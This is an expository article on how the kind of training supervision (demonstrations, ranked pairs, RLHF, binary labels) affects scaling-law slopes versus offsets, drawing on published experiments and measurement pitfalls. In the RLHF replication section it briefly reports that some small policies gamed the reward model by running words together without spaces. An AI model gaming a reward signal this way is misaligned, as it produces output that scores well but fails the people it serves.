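# How the Type of Training Supervision Affects Scaling Law Slopes

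## Scaling curves and kinds of supervision

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. Researchers fit these formulas to results from small models and use them to predict how large ones will perform. Supervision is the information a model receives during training about what it should produce. It ranges from finished examples written by people to a mark of right or wrong. The question here is whether the form of supervision changes how fast a model improves with scale, or only how good it is at a given size.

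*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) compared two ways of training language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on articles that each came with two summaries ranked by people. In the first, a model learned to reproduce the better summary. In the second, it learned to score the better summary higher than the worse one. When tested on new pairs, the models trained to rank summaries picked the one people preferred more often. A gap at one model size doesn't show whether the advantage of ranking grows with scale. If it does, trials on small models understate the benefit of ranking for large ones, whereas a constant gap would mean that ranking gives the same advantage at every size.

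### The power law

The usual formula for model size is

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the loss, a measure of error. For language models, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over a text. E is the error that remains however large the model gets. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable, and it sets the ceiling on performance, which appears as a floor on a plot of loss. The rest, A·N^(−α), is the reducible error. Plotted against N on logarithmic axes, it forms a straight line whose steepness is α and whose height depends on A.

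If α = 0.1, increasing the parameter count tenfold multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. With α = 0.2, the factor is 0.63. The table shows the reducible error for three training recipes, with the first recipe's error set to 1 at the starting size.

| Size relative to the start | α = 0.1 | α = 0.1, A halved | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
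| 100 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Halving A is a large gain, since the first recipe would need a model 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024 times larger to get the same improvement from size alone. That factor is the same in every row, which is why the advantage is called an offset. The steeper recipe has no advantage at the starting size, but its advantage grows without limit. At 10 times the starting size, it is equivalent to making the first recipe's model another 10 times larger, and at 100 times, another 100 times larger. It matches the halved A at 1,024 times the starting size and does better beyond that. Stopping the experiment at 100 times the starting size would therefore lead to choosing the worse recipe for every model more than 1,024 times the starting size.

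The table makes the first and third curves meet at the starting size. Some such convention is needed because A means little on its own when exponents differ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted curves against training computation for two network designs: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, the basis of today's large language models. The LSTM had A = 39.7 and an exponent of 0.067, while the Transformer had A = 86.2 and an exponent of 0.093. The LSTM has the higher error throughout the range of the fit, even though its A is less than half the Transformer's. A is the error extrapolated back to a training budget of a single arithmetic operation, which is too small for any model to exist.

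### Four measures of scale

Besides model size, N, researchers can scale the amount of training data, D, and training computation, C. They count D in tokens for text and in comparisons or labelled examples for other signals. They measure C in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a Transformer, C is roughly 6·N·D.

These three do not share an exponent. The best-known joint fit comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose 2022 work introduced the Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues give its constants:

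L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

By this formula, a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a reducible error of about 0.89. Increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the reducible error to about 0.44, which implies an exponent of about 0.15 in computation. When a developer divides computation optimally between model size and data, the exponents α and β combine into αβ/(α + β), which is always smaller than either. The same models therefore have a slope of 0.34 in parameters, 0.28 in tokens and 0.15 in computation, so a claim that one training signal "scales better" than another is incomplete without the axis.

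The fourth measure is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A model can reason longer before it replies, or write many candidate answers and submit the best. In one test, Askell and colleagues had models write 100 versions of each Python function in a set, ranked them with a trained scorer, and measured how often the top choice among k versions was correct. Training stays fixed in such a test while k grows.

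A scaling curve plots performance against one of these measures, with the rest of the recipe held constant or retuned for each point. Performance can be measured by loss or by another metric, such as accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a pure power law eventually stops fitting it, and researchers who study reinforcement learning on language models often fit an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve instead.

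### What the learner receives

The simplest signal is a demonstration. The learner receives a request x and a finished answer y, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The imitation loss is

L_imitation = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave one percent adds 4.6. Nothing in this signal marks any answer as bad. A developer with examples of mixed quality must either discard the weaker ones or train the model to reproduce them too.

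With a ranked pair, the learner receives two answers to the same request and the information that one is better. The model now outputs a score r for each answer, and the pairwise preference loss is

L_preference = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

The loss on a pair of answers is minus the logarithm of the probability that the better answer wins. This probability comes from the same kind of model that produces Elo ratings for chess players, and it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the better answer leads by two points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Each label records only which of two answers is better, but from enough pairs a model can learn to rank answers across a wide range of quality.

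A correct/incorrect label doesn't reflect a graded scale of quality. For example, code either passes its tests or fails them. Askell and colleagues still wrote such data as pairs, with a correct answer ranked over an incorrect one, and used the same pairwise loss for binary and ranked tasks. In their experiments, "ranked" and "binary" therefore describe the judgments, not the loss function. They acknowledge that the border is blurry, since passing tests is binary but code quality looks like a continuum.

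In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training aims to maximise the average reward over these answers. The reward doesn't show the model a better answer, so the model has to find one by trial and error. The training data also change as the model does, and for this reason *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may follow different scaling laws from training on a fixed set of examples.

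The last signal is a teacher's probabilities. A demonstration contains one token at each position, while a teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. In Askell and colleagues' version, teacher and student began as the same network. The teacher was given a 4,600-word prompt of model conversations, and the student learned to behave as though it had the prompt too. Their models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a full set of probabilities at one position contains 65,536 numbers.

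The source of a training signal is separate from its form. A model can write the demonstrations, rank the pairs or mark the answers, and it may be stronger or weaker than the model it trains.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method that made ranked pairs central to language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), joins several of these signals. It usually starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, and then has three steps:

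1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many requests, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices with the pairwise loss, so that it can score answers nobody has judged.
3. The first model, now called the policy, writes new answers, receives the reward model's scores and learns to raise them. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the reward model is least trustworthy on answers unlike those it learned from.

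The reward model and the policy are separate networks, each with its own size to scale, and a steep curve for the reward model does not guarantee one for the policy. Askell and colleagues expected the policy to improve "roughly in proportion" to the reward model because they thought recognising good behaviour and producing it should be closely linked. That was a reasonable guess, but their scaling experiments measured only how well models recognise good behaviour.

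### What sets the exponent

For several years most researchers held that the task and its data determine the exponent, and that network design mostly changes the offset. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) is the main early source for this view. The team, at Baidu, trained models on increasingly large subsets of each dataset and searched for the best model size at each step. The exponents in training data differed widely between tasks. They were 0.066 for word prediction, about 0.13 for translation, 0.31 for image classification and 0.30 for speech recognition. At these rates, ten times as much data halves the error in speech recognition but cuts it by only 14 percent in word prediction.

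Within a task, almost nothing changed the exponent. Two quite different recurrent networks for word prediction gave nearly identical slopes. For character prediction, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent but barely changed the exponent (0.095 against 0.094). "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent," they wrote.

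Their speech experiment comes closest to addressing supervision. The two speech systems differed in both design and training loss. One used a loss that sums over all the ways of aligning the audio with the transcript, and the other used cross-entropy on each output character. The error of both fell with the same exponent of 0.299, so changing the loss function did not change the slope. However, both systems learned from the same human transcripts, so the information they received was the same. The image results show that the choice of metric can also change the slope, even when training stays the same. Counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses, instead of its first, raised the exponent from 0.31 to 0.49.

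*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found exponents of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in computation. (The fits had no E term, which is part of why these figures are so much lower than Hoffmann's.) At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few percent. People often cite this work as evidence that the data determine the exponent, but it cannot show that by itself, because every model was trained on the same collection of web text. One result even hints against that claim, since LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

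Later work supports that hint. Gundlach and colleagues found that the slope in computation rose from 0.067 for the LSTM to 0.089 for an early-style Transformer, and that most later refinements of the Transformer left it nearly unchanged, at 0.093. However, their models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They made networks deeper partway through training, and the saving in computation over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30-fold at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55-fold at 10^20. A run at eight times the largest budget used in the fit matched the predicted curve.

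Researchers now also disagree about whether the training text affects the exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from measured properties of the text alone. They predicted 0.185 for a set of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and small Transformers trained on each had exponents close to these values. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the data exponent is about one third for current language models whatever the text, and that data and design both affect the coefficients. The first result concerns models limited by a small dataset and the second concerns a single pass over a very large one, so each may be right in its own range.

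These later studies all trained on next-token prediction and did not vary the kind of supervision. But because of them, we can no longer assume that changing the recipe moves only the offset. Chen and colleagues also found that a variant with a steeper curve lost its improvement in exponent when trained with the standard Transformer's settings instead of its own, which counts against some of the older reports of equal slopes.

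## Telling a steeper slope from a higher starting point

Showing that one training signal gives a steeper curve than another is harder than showing that it gives better models. A study supports a claim about slope to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. It trains models with both signals at several sizes, spread over a wide range.
2. Both signals get the same amount of data or labelling effort.
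3. The researchers tune settings such as the learning rate for each signal at each size.
4. Performance stays well away from the limits of the test and of whoever grades the answers.
5. The study gives the uncertainty on each exponent, and separate exponents fit clearly better than a shared one.
6. The fitted curves correctly predict larger models that the researchers left out of the fit.

Most scaling studies fall short of this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law. Only 13 trained a model with more than two billion parameters.

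### The choice of measure

Suppose researchers train some models with Signal 1 and others with Signal 2, then test them all on the same questions. They express accuracy as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 73 percent becomes 1. With either signal, a tenfold increase in model size adds 1 to the log-odds, and at every size the log-odds are 1 higher with Signal 2.

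| Relative size | Accuracy, Signal 1 | Accuracy, Signal 2 | Gap in points | Signal 1's error rate divided by Signal 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 27% | 50% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 95% | 7 | 2.5 |

Signal 2's lead grows from 15 to 23 points between the two smallest sizes, then shrinks to 7 by the largest. Someone who tested only the two smallest sizes might therefore conclude that Signal 2 scales better, while someone who tested only the three largest might conclude the opposite. Plotting the error rate on logarithmic axes, as for a power law, makes Signal 2 look steeper across the whole range. A power law drawn through the first and last rows has an exponent of 0.22 for Signal 1 and 0.30 for Signal 2, although their slopes in log-odds are equal throughout. This matters for interpreting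 the results of Askell and colleagues, who plotted the advantage of ranking over imitation as a difference in accuracy.

A model trained on Signal 1 has to be larger to match one trained on Signal 2, and how much larger does not depend on which measure is used. Here it has to be ten times larger in every row, so the advantage of Signal 2 is an offset. Curves that cross are also informative, because they still cross when the axes are changed.

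A factor that grows with size suggests a steeper slope, but it can also come from a higher ceiling. A simple curve for accuracy that has an offset, a slope and a ceiling is

accuracy = K / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ s))

Here, s is the size relative to the smallest model, K is the ceiling, a sets the offset, and b is the slope. In the table, K is 100 percent and b is 1 for both signals, while a is −2 for Signal 1 and −1 for Signal 2.

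Two signals can also share a = −2 and b = 1 but have different ceilings, one at 80 percent and the other at 95 percent. Their accuracies are then 10 and 11 percent at the smallest size, 40 and 48 percent at 100 times that size, and 70 and 84 percent at 10,000 times. To match the accuracy of models with the higher ceiling, models with the lower ceiling have to be 1.6 times larger at the smallest size and 7.7 times larger at 1,000 times that size. At 10,000 times, they can't match it at any size, because 84 percent is above their ceiling. Until the curves begin to level off, a higher ceiling is very hard to tell from a steeper slope.

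### Elo scores and game rewards

A poor measure can also hide a regular trend. Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning to train agents for two games: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. They compared two ways of measuring the same agents, though not different training signals. One measure was mean return, the average reward an agent collects in a game. The other was an Elo score. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels, and in each pairing, the agent with the higher return on a level won that level. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, with random play set at zero. Elo is log-odds on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one.

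Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, gaining about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase. The team fitted these lines to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs and tested them at ten and a hundred times the largest of those budgets. A straight line worked much less well for mean return, fitting well but extrapolating poorly in Starpilot and failing to fit in Craftax. The team thinks this is because the size of the rewards does not track learning continuously.

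The Elo lines predicted the level of performance better than its slope. At 10^19 FLOPs, the agents in both games scored about 80 points below the line, an error of 11 percentage points in win rate, which is good for a hundredfold extrapolation. But over the last tenfold increase in compute, Craftax agents of the recommended size gained only about 123 points, where the line implied 224. In Starpilot they gained 210, where the line implied 241. Imperfect settings might explain the shortfall, since the team extrapolated the settings for its largest runs instead of tuning them. The curve may also have been bending already, and a single prediction close to the right level isn't enough to rule that out.

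The overall trend in Craftax also reversed over part of the compute range. The larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOPs, behind at 3×10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. A study confined to the range where it was behind would have wrongly concluded that larger models do worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents first learned to fight enemies and then dropped that skill as they learned to enter the dungeon. On this explanation, agents temporarily needed no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more data for the same computation.

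### When the judge is the limit

The people who judged the models seem to have limited Askell and colleagues' results. Contractors chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply, in about 6,000 comparisons. The Elo score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. The team did not believe that its two largest models were equally capable and blamed the raters, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require better-trained raters.

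A weak judge could produce such a plateau even if the real slope stayed the same. Suppose each model is 200 Elo points better than the next smaller one, so that a perfect judge prefers it 76 percent of the time. A judge who sees the difference only half of the time, and otherwise guesses, prefers it 63 percent of the time, which looks like a lead of 92 points. As the models improve, their differences may become subtler. If the judge now sees them only a fifth of the time, the better model wins 55 percent of the comparisons and its lead looks like 36 points, so the measured slope has fallen by more than half.

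This can reverse a comparison between training signals. Models trained on the more effective signal reach the judge's limit sooner, so their curve flattens first and seems to have the shallower slope. The same can happen when the judge is a reward model or a language model, or when a test's answer key has mistakes.

### Equal data and separate tuning

Unequal data budgets can make two series of models appear to have different slopes when their slopes are the same. Suppose two series of language models, each ranging from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, follow Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, which has an exponent of 0.34 in parameters. One series is trained on one billion tokens and the other on 100 billion. The limited data adds a constant to the loss, which is 1.24 for the smaller dataset and 0.34 for the larger. Someone who subtracts only the formula's irreducible loss, E =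 1.69, and draws a power law through the smallest and largest models gets exponents of 0.08 and 0.17, so the series with more data seems to have twice the slope. Subtracting each series' added constant as well brings both exponents back to 0.34.

It isn't obvious what counts as an equal budget for different kinds of supervision. People can usually compare two answers faster than they can write one, so a study can match the number of examples or the hours of labour, but seldom both.

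The best training settings also change with model size. For the models that Li and colleagues trained, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) was four times higher at 12 million parameters than at one billion. When they used a single rate for all sizes, the fitted laws changed a lot. A rate that suits the small models makes the large ones perform worse, which tends to flatten the curve, while a rate that suits the large ones tends to steepen it.

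Research on optimisers shows that tuning can determine whether an advantage looks like an offset or a difference in slope. Some newer optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, reach a given loss with less computation than AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers rigorously and found that the advantage of these newer ones shrank from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, studied a similar range of sizes but derived rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. The advantage stayed close to 1.4-fold with these rules and quickly vanished with the wrong ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of settings explains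 most of the conflicting results in their field, but the two studies differ in other ways too.

Small tuning mistakes matter because the curves are so shallow. Qiu and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in the estimated computation. Readers can at least check whether each method got the same tuning budget, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists among the things every comparison of optimisers should report.

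### Uncertainty in the exponent

After a tenfold increase in scale, an exponent of 0.12 leaves 4.5 percent less reducible error than an exponent of 0.10. After a thousandfold increase, it leaves 13 percent less. If repeated runs of the same recipe differ by a few percent, only the wider range can separate the two exponents. The number of sizes also matters. Cagnetta and colleagues call an error bar based on three points "essentially degenerate", since three points almost fully determine the line. A wide range may also extend beyond the region where the power law holds, which lies between an early plateau, where the model makes little more than a best guess, and the final floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an exponent describes the interval it was fitted on.

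The assumed floor can change the exponent more than the training method does. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent for one set of runs rises from 0.048 to 0.074 as the limit on the fitted floor is relaxed, whereas five optimisers that share a floor have exponents between 0.073 and 0.077. Counting computation differently also changes the exponent, from 0.065 to 0.074. Exponents from two papers are therefore comparable only if both treat the floor and count computation the same way.

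Even a large study leaves some uncertainty about the exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law to 240 data points and estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means drawing 240 points at random with replacement, refitting the law, and repeating this to see how much the results vary. The estimated exponent for model size was 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02. If the exponents for two training signals were each measured this precisely, they would have to differ by nearly 0.06 to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

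Extrapolation makes the problem worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. When extended to 300 times the largest training budget, these curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, even two curves within 1 percent of the best fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

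A direct test for a difference in slope is to fit all the curves twice, once with a separate exponent for each method and once with a shared exponent, leaving the offsets and ceilings free. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) reports this test for nine methods of learning from tables, on eight datasets with up to about ten million examples, with most of the methods retuned at every data size. On seven of the datasets, sharing the exponent lowered R², the proportion of the variation that the curves explain, by less than 0.01. The shared exponents ranged from 0.006 to 0.34 across datasets, so the slope depended far more on the task than on the method, as Hestness and colleagues had also found. Here too, the methods all learned from the same labels. A small change in R² is also only weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because a free ceiling can compensate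 for part of a difference in slope.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argue in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that a scaling law should be judged by its error when extrapolated, not by how well it fits, because many curves can fit the same points. The most useful quantity to predict is the performance gap between two training signals. A fit with separate exponents and a fit with a shared one may match the existing models equally well but predict different gaps at ten times the largest size. Training a few models with each signal at that size can show which fit is right.

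## Human rankings compared with human demonstrations

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of human rankings against human demonstrations. The demonstrations were the short summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), that Reddit users often add to their long posts. The OpenAI team kept 123,169 posts with summaries between 24 and 48 tokens long, and trained imitation models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce the summaries. Hired labellers also made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, which the team used for RLHF at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each RLHF policy started from the imitation model of the same size.

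Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation model ten times larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, RLHF therefore improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 70 percent. No imitation model came close to matching it, so the equivalent increase in size is unknown. Without an estimate at this second size, we can't tell whether RLHF gives a constant offset or a steeper slope.

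The measure also limits how high imitation can score. A model that reproduced the posters' writing perfectly would win half of its comparisons with that writing, whatever its size. The team had its models pick the most probable token at each step, which may lift an imitation model somewhat above half. RLHF has no such limit, so its lead could widen with model size simply because imitation has reached its ceiling.

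Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to prefer those. Stiennon and colleagues estimated this by fitting a model that predicted the winner of each comparison from the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal.

The RLHF models also had a larger budget, because they used the same demonstrations as the imitation models plus thousands of hours of labelling. A fair test would have spent similar time on collecting new, high-quality demonstrations, but the team considered this too expensive. Better demonstrations might have raised the imitation curve considerably.

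The team also tested its models on news articles, which none of them had been trained to summarise. Labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Training on summaries | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt only) | 4.11 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 | 0.15 |
| RLHF on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 | 0.39 |

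RLHF models gained more than twice as much from the extra size as imitation models did, but models with no training on summaries gained the most. Adjusting every score to a length of 150 characters, using the team's own estimates of how length affects quality, leaves the gains almost the same (0.46 with no summary training, 0.16 with imitation and 0.38 with RLHF). Imitating Reddit summaries may therefore have flattened the scaling curve on news, and RLHF may have recovered most of the loss. The comparison covers only two model sizes, so it only hints at this effect.

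The reward model experiments come closer to a proper scaling study. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, ten times as many comparisons would add roughly 4 points, and ten times as many parameters would add roughly 6. These gains can't continue for long, because people disagree about summaries. On one set of summary pairs, two labellers agreed 69 percent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model already agreed with a labeller 71 percent of the time.

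*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced the whole procedure with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each with four random seeds. Reward-model accuracy rose with model size from 62.8 to 66.9 and then 68.9 percent, a gain of 2.8 points per doubling of model size at first and 1.5 points later, close to the original figure. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own nearly 80 percent of the time, and RLHF beat imitation at every summary length.

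But two of the four runs at one billion parameters failed. Their policies learned to run words together without spaces, which earned high scores from the reward model, but the GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Because only small models failed, averaging over seeds makes the RLHF curve look steeper than it would with the successful runs alone. The team used the same learning rate for every stage and model size, which may have contributed to the failures.

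### Seven sizes and nine tasks

Askell and colleagues compared the two signals over a much wider range of model sizes. They used seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. They also used nine tasks, which they grouped by the kind of judgment involved.

| Task | What the model has to choose | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | The better of two summaries, from Stiennon and colleagues' data | Ranked |
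| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an event | Ranked |
| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two scenarios | Ranked |
| Code Correctness | A Python function that passes its tests | Binary |
| Lambada | The correct completion of a passage | Binary |
| Commonsense Morality | Whether an action is morally acceptable | Binary |
| Deontology | Whether a statement about duty is reasonable | Binary |
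| Justice | Whether a statement about fairness is reasonable | Binary |
| Virtue | Whether a character shows a given trait | Binary |

Askell and colleagues trained each imitation model on only the good item of every pair. They trained the pairwise models on the same judgments but included the rejected items. In the test, an imitation model's choice was the item to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token, and a pairwise model's choice was the item to which it gave the higher score.

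On all three ranked tasks, the pairwise loss clearly outperformed imitation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the six binary tasks, the two methods did about equally well at every size. The team describes the scaling result differently in different places, saying that ranked preference modelling scales "somewhat better", "significantly better" or "often" more favourably than imitation.

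For the code experiment, the most elaborate of the nine, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests and deleted each function's code, leaving its name, inputs and description. Code models of every size up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight versions of each training function, and the team used the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect. One set of models was trained to imitate the correct versions and another to score correct versions above incorrect ones.

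For each held-out function, a scorer ranked 100 versions written by a model of the same size. The team then computed how often the top choice among k versions would be correct, averaged over all possible draws of k:

accuracy at k = Σ c_i · C(100 − i, k − 1) / C(100, k)

Here c_i is 1 if the version ranked i-th is correct and 0 otherwise, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the probability that the draw includes the i-th version and no higher-ranked version. For k = 10, the top-ranked version has a weight of 10 percent and the second has 9.1 percent.

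Imitation and the pairwise loss gave similar accuracy. Both fell short of a perfect ranking, so one could have outperformed the other. In some tests, accuracy dropped as k grew because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong program that the scorer ranked first.

### Copying mediocre answers

Askell and colleagues attribute the difference between ranked and binary tasks to variation in the quality of examples. In ranked tasks, a developer using imitation must either discard the weaker examples or train the model to copy them. Binary tasks avoid this problem because every correct answer is worth copying.

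Suppose the two items in each pair are drawn at random from a collection whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better items then have an average quality of 67, and a quarter of them fall below the collection's median. Keeping only items above 90 would remove these weak items but discard nine tenths of the data. Binary labels, by contrast, keep all incorrect items out of the imitation set.

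A later experiment supports the part about quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations and trained it further on answers written by Qwen models of various sizes. Imitation helped only when the model writing the answers was stronger than the one being trained. Preference training, which paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, helped even when both were weaker than the model being trained. Preference training with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones led to larger gains than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model.

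The comparison somewhat favours preference training because the team picked the best-performing preference dataset at each level of answer quality. The team also varied answer quality rather than model size. Still, the results suggest that if the demonstrations stay the same, a larger model will eventually outperform the people or models who wrote them, and imitation will stop helping. Rankings can keep helping as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one. On a plot of performance against model size, imitation would first show a shallower slope than preference training and then a lower ceiling.

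The explanation is less convincing for the experiment it was meant to explain, because in every task Askell and colleagues had the models choose between existing answers rather than write their own. A model trained to imitate mediocre summaries will write mediocre summaries, but it could still be good at recognising better ones.

### What the gap measures

Imitation models may recognise quality poorly because their log-probabilities are used as quality scores. Even a perfect imitation model's log-probability reflects only how common a text is among preferred answers. Suppose a bland summary makes up 2 percent of the winners and 3 percent of the losers, while a sharper one makes up 0.5 percent of the winners and 0.1 percent of the losers. The imitation model ranks the bland summary higher because it is four times as common among winners. But if winners and losers are drawn independently, the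 sharper summary beats the bland one 7.5 times as often as it loses to it (0.5 × 3 against 2 × 0.1). More parameters would not correct this, so imitation has a lower ceiling on such a test.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured, at two model sizes, how often imitation models (scored by log-probability) and reward models agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Imitation, 1.3B | Imitation, 6.7B | Reward model, 1.3B | Reward model, 6.7B |
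|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation model | 58.7% | 61.9% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B imitation model | 54.5% | 54.3% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 48.0% | 47.3% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

The reward models gained between 2 and 5 points from the larger size, while the imitation models gained 3 points in one case and nothing in the others. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so no single row is conclusive, but all three differences are in the same direction as Askell and colleagues' result. Imitation is weaker partly because of a length bias. Log-probability favoured the shorter summary in 70 to 74 percent of pairs, while labellers slightly favoured the longer one. Askell and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging log-probability over tokens, and found that this significantly improved imitation's accuracy.

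The same RLHF experiments show why a model's log-probabilities are a poor measure of how well it writes. An imitation model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote usable summaries but did slightly worse than chance at ranking summaries written by the RLHF model. A widening gap in ranking accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the gap in writing quality widens at the same rate.

For four of the six binary tasks, equal results are close to a mathematical necessity. In the ethics sets, the answer is one of two labels, such as acceptable or unacceptable. Let z_right and z_wrong be the scores a network gives the two labels before it converts them to probabilities. If it gives almost no probability to any other word, the imitation loss is

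−log[e^(z_right) / (e^(z_right) + e^(z_wrong))] = log(1 + e^(z_wrong − z_right))

which is the pairwise loss. Showing a model the right label already tells it that the other label is wrong, so pairing the two adds no information. The networks still differ in one way, since the pairwise version reads each label before scoring it.

That leaves code and Lambada as the binary tasks on which the methods could have differed, and pretraining favours imitation on both. The code models had already been trained on 100 billion tokens of Python. Lambada tests the continuation of a passage, which is what all language models are trained to do during pretraining. Askell and colleagues acknowledge both points, and give the Python training as a reason why their result differs from that of Cobbe and colleagues, who found that learning to check answers helped when they had only thousands of maths problems to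 train on.

Some of the ranked tasks put imitation at a disadvantage that has little to do with ranking. Language models wrote all the wrong continuations in HellaSwag, so the pairwise loss can teach a model to spot machine-written text. An imitation model is never trained on the wrong continuations, so it cannot learn to do this. The team avoided the problem in the code experiment by using only functions written by models. Another of their results suggests that learning to spot machine-written text matters. Training models to tell human Reddit comments from machine-written ones improved their later accuracy on HellaSwag significantly more than training them to tell popular comments from unpopular ones.

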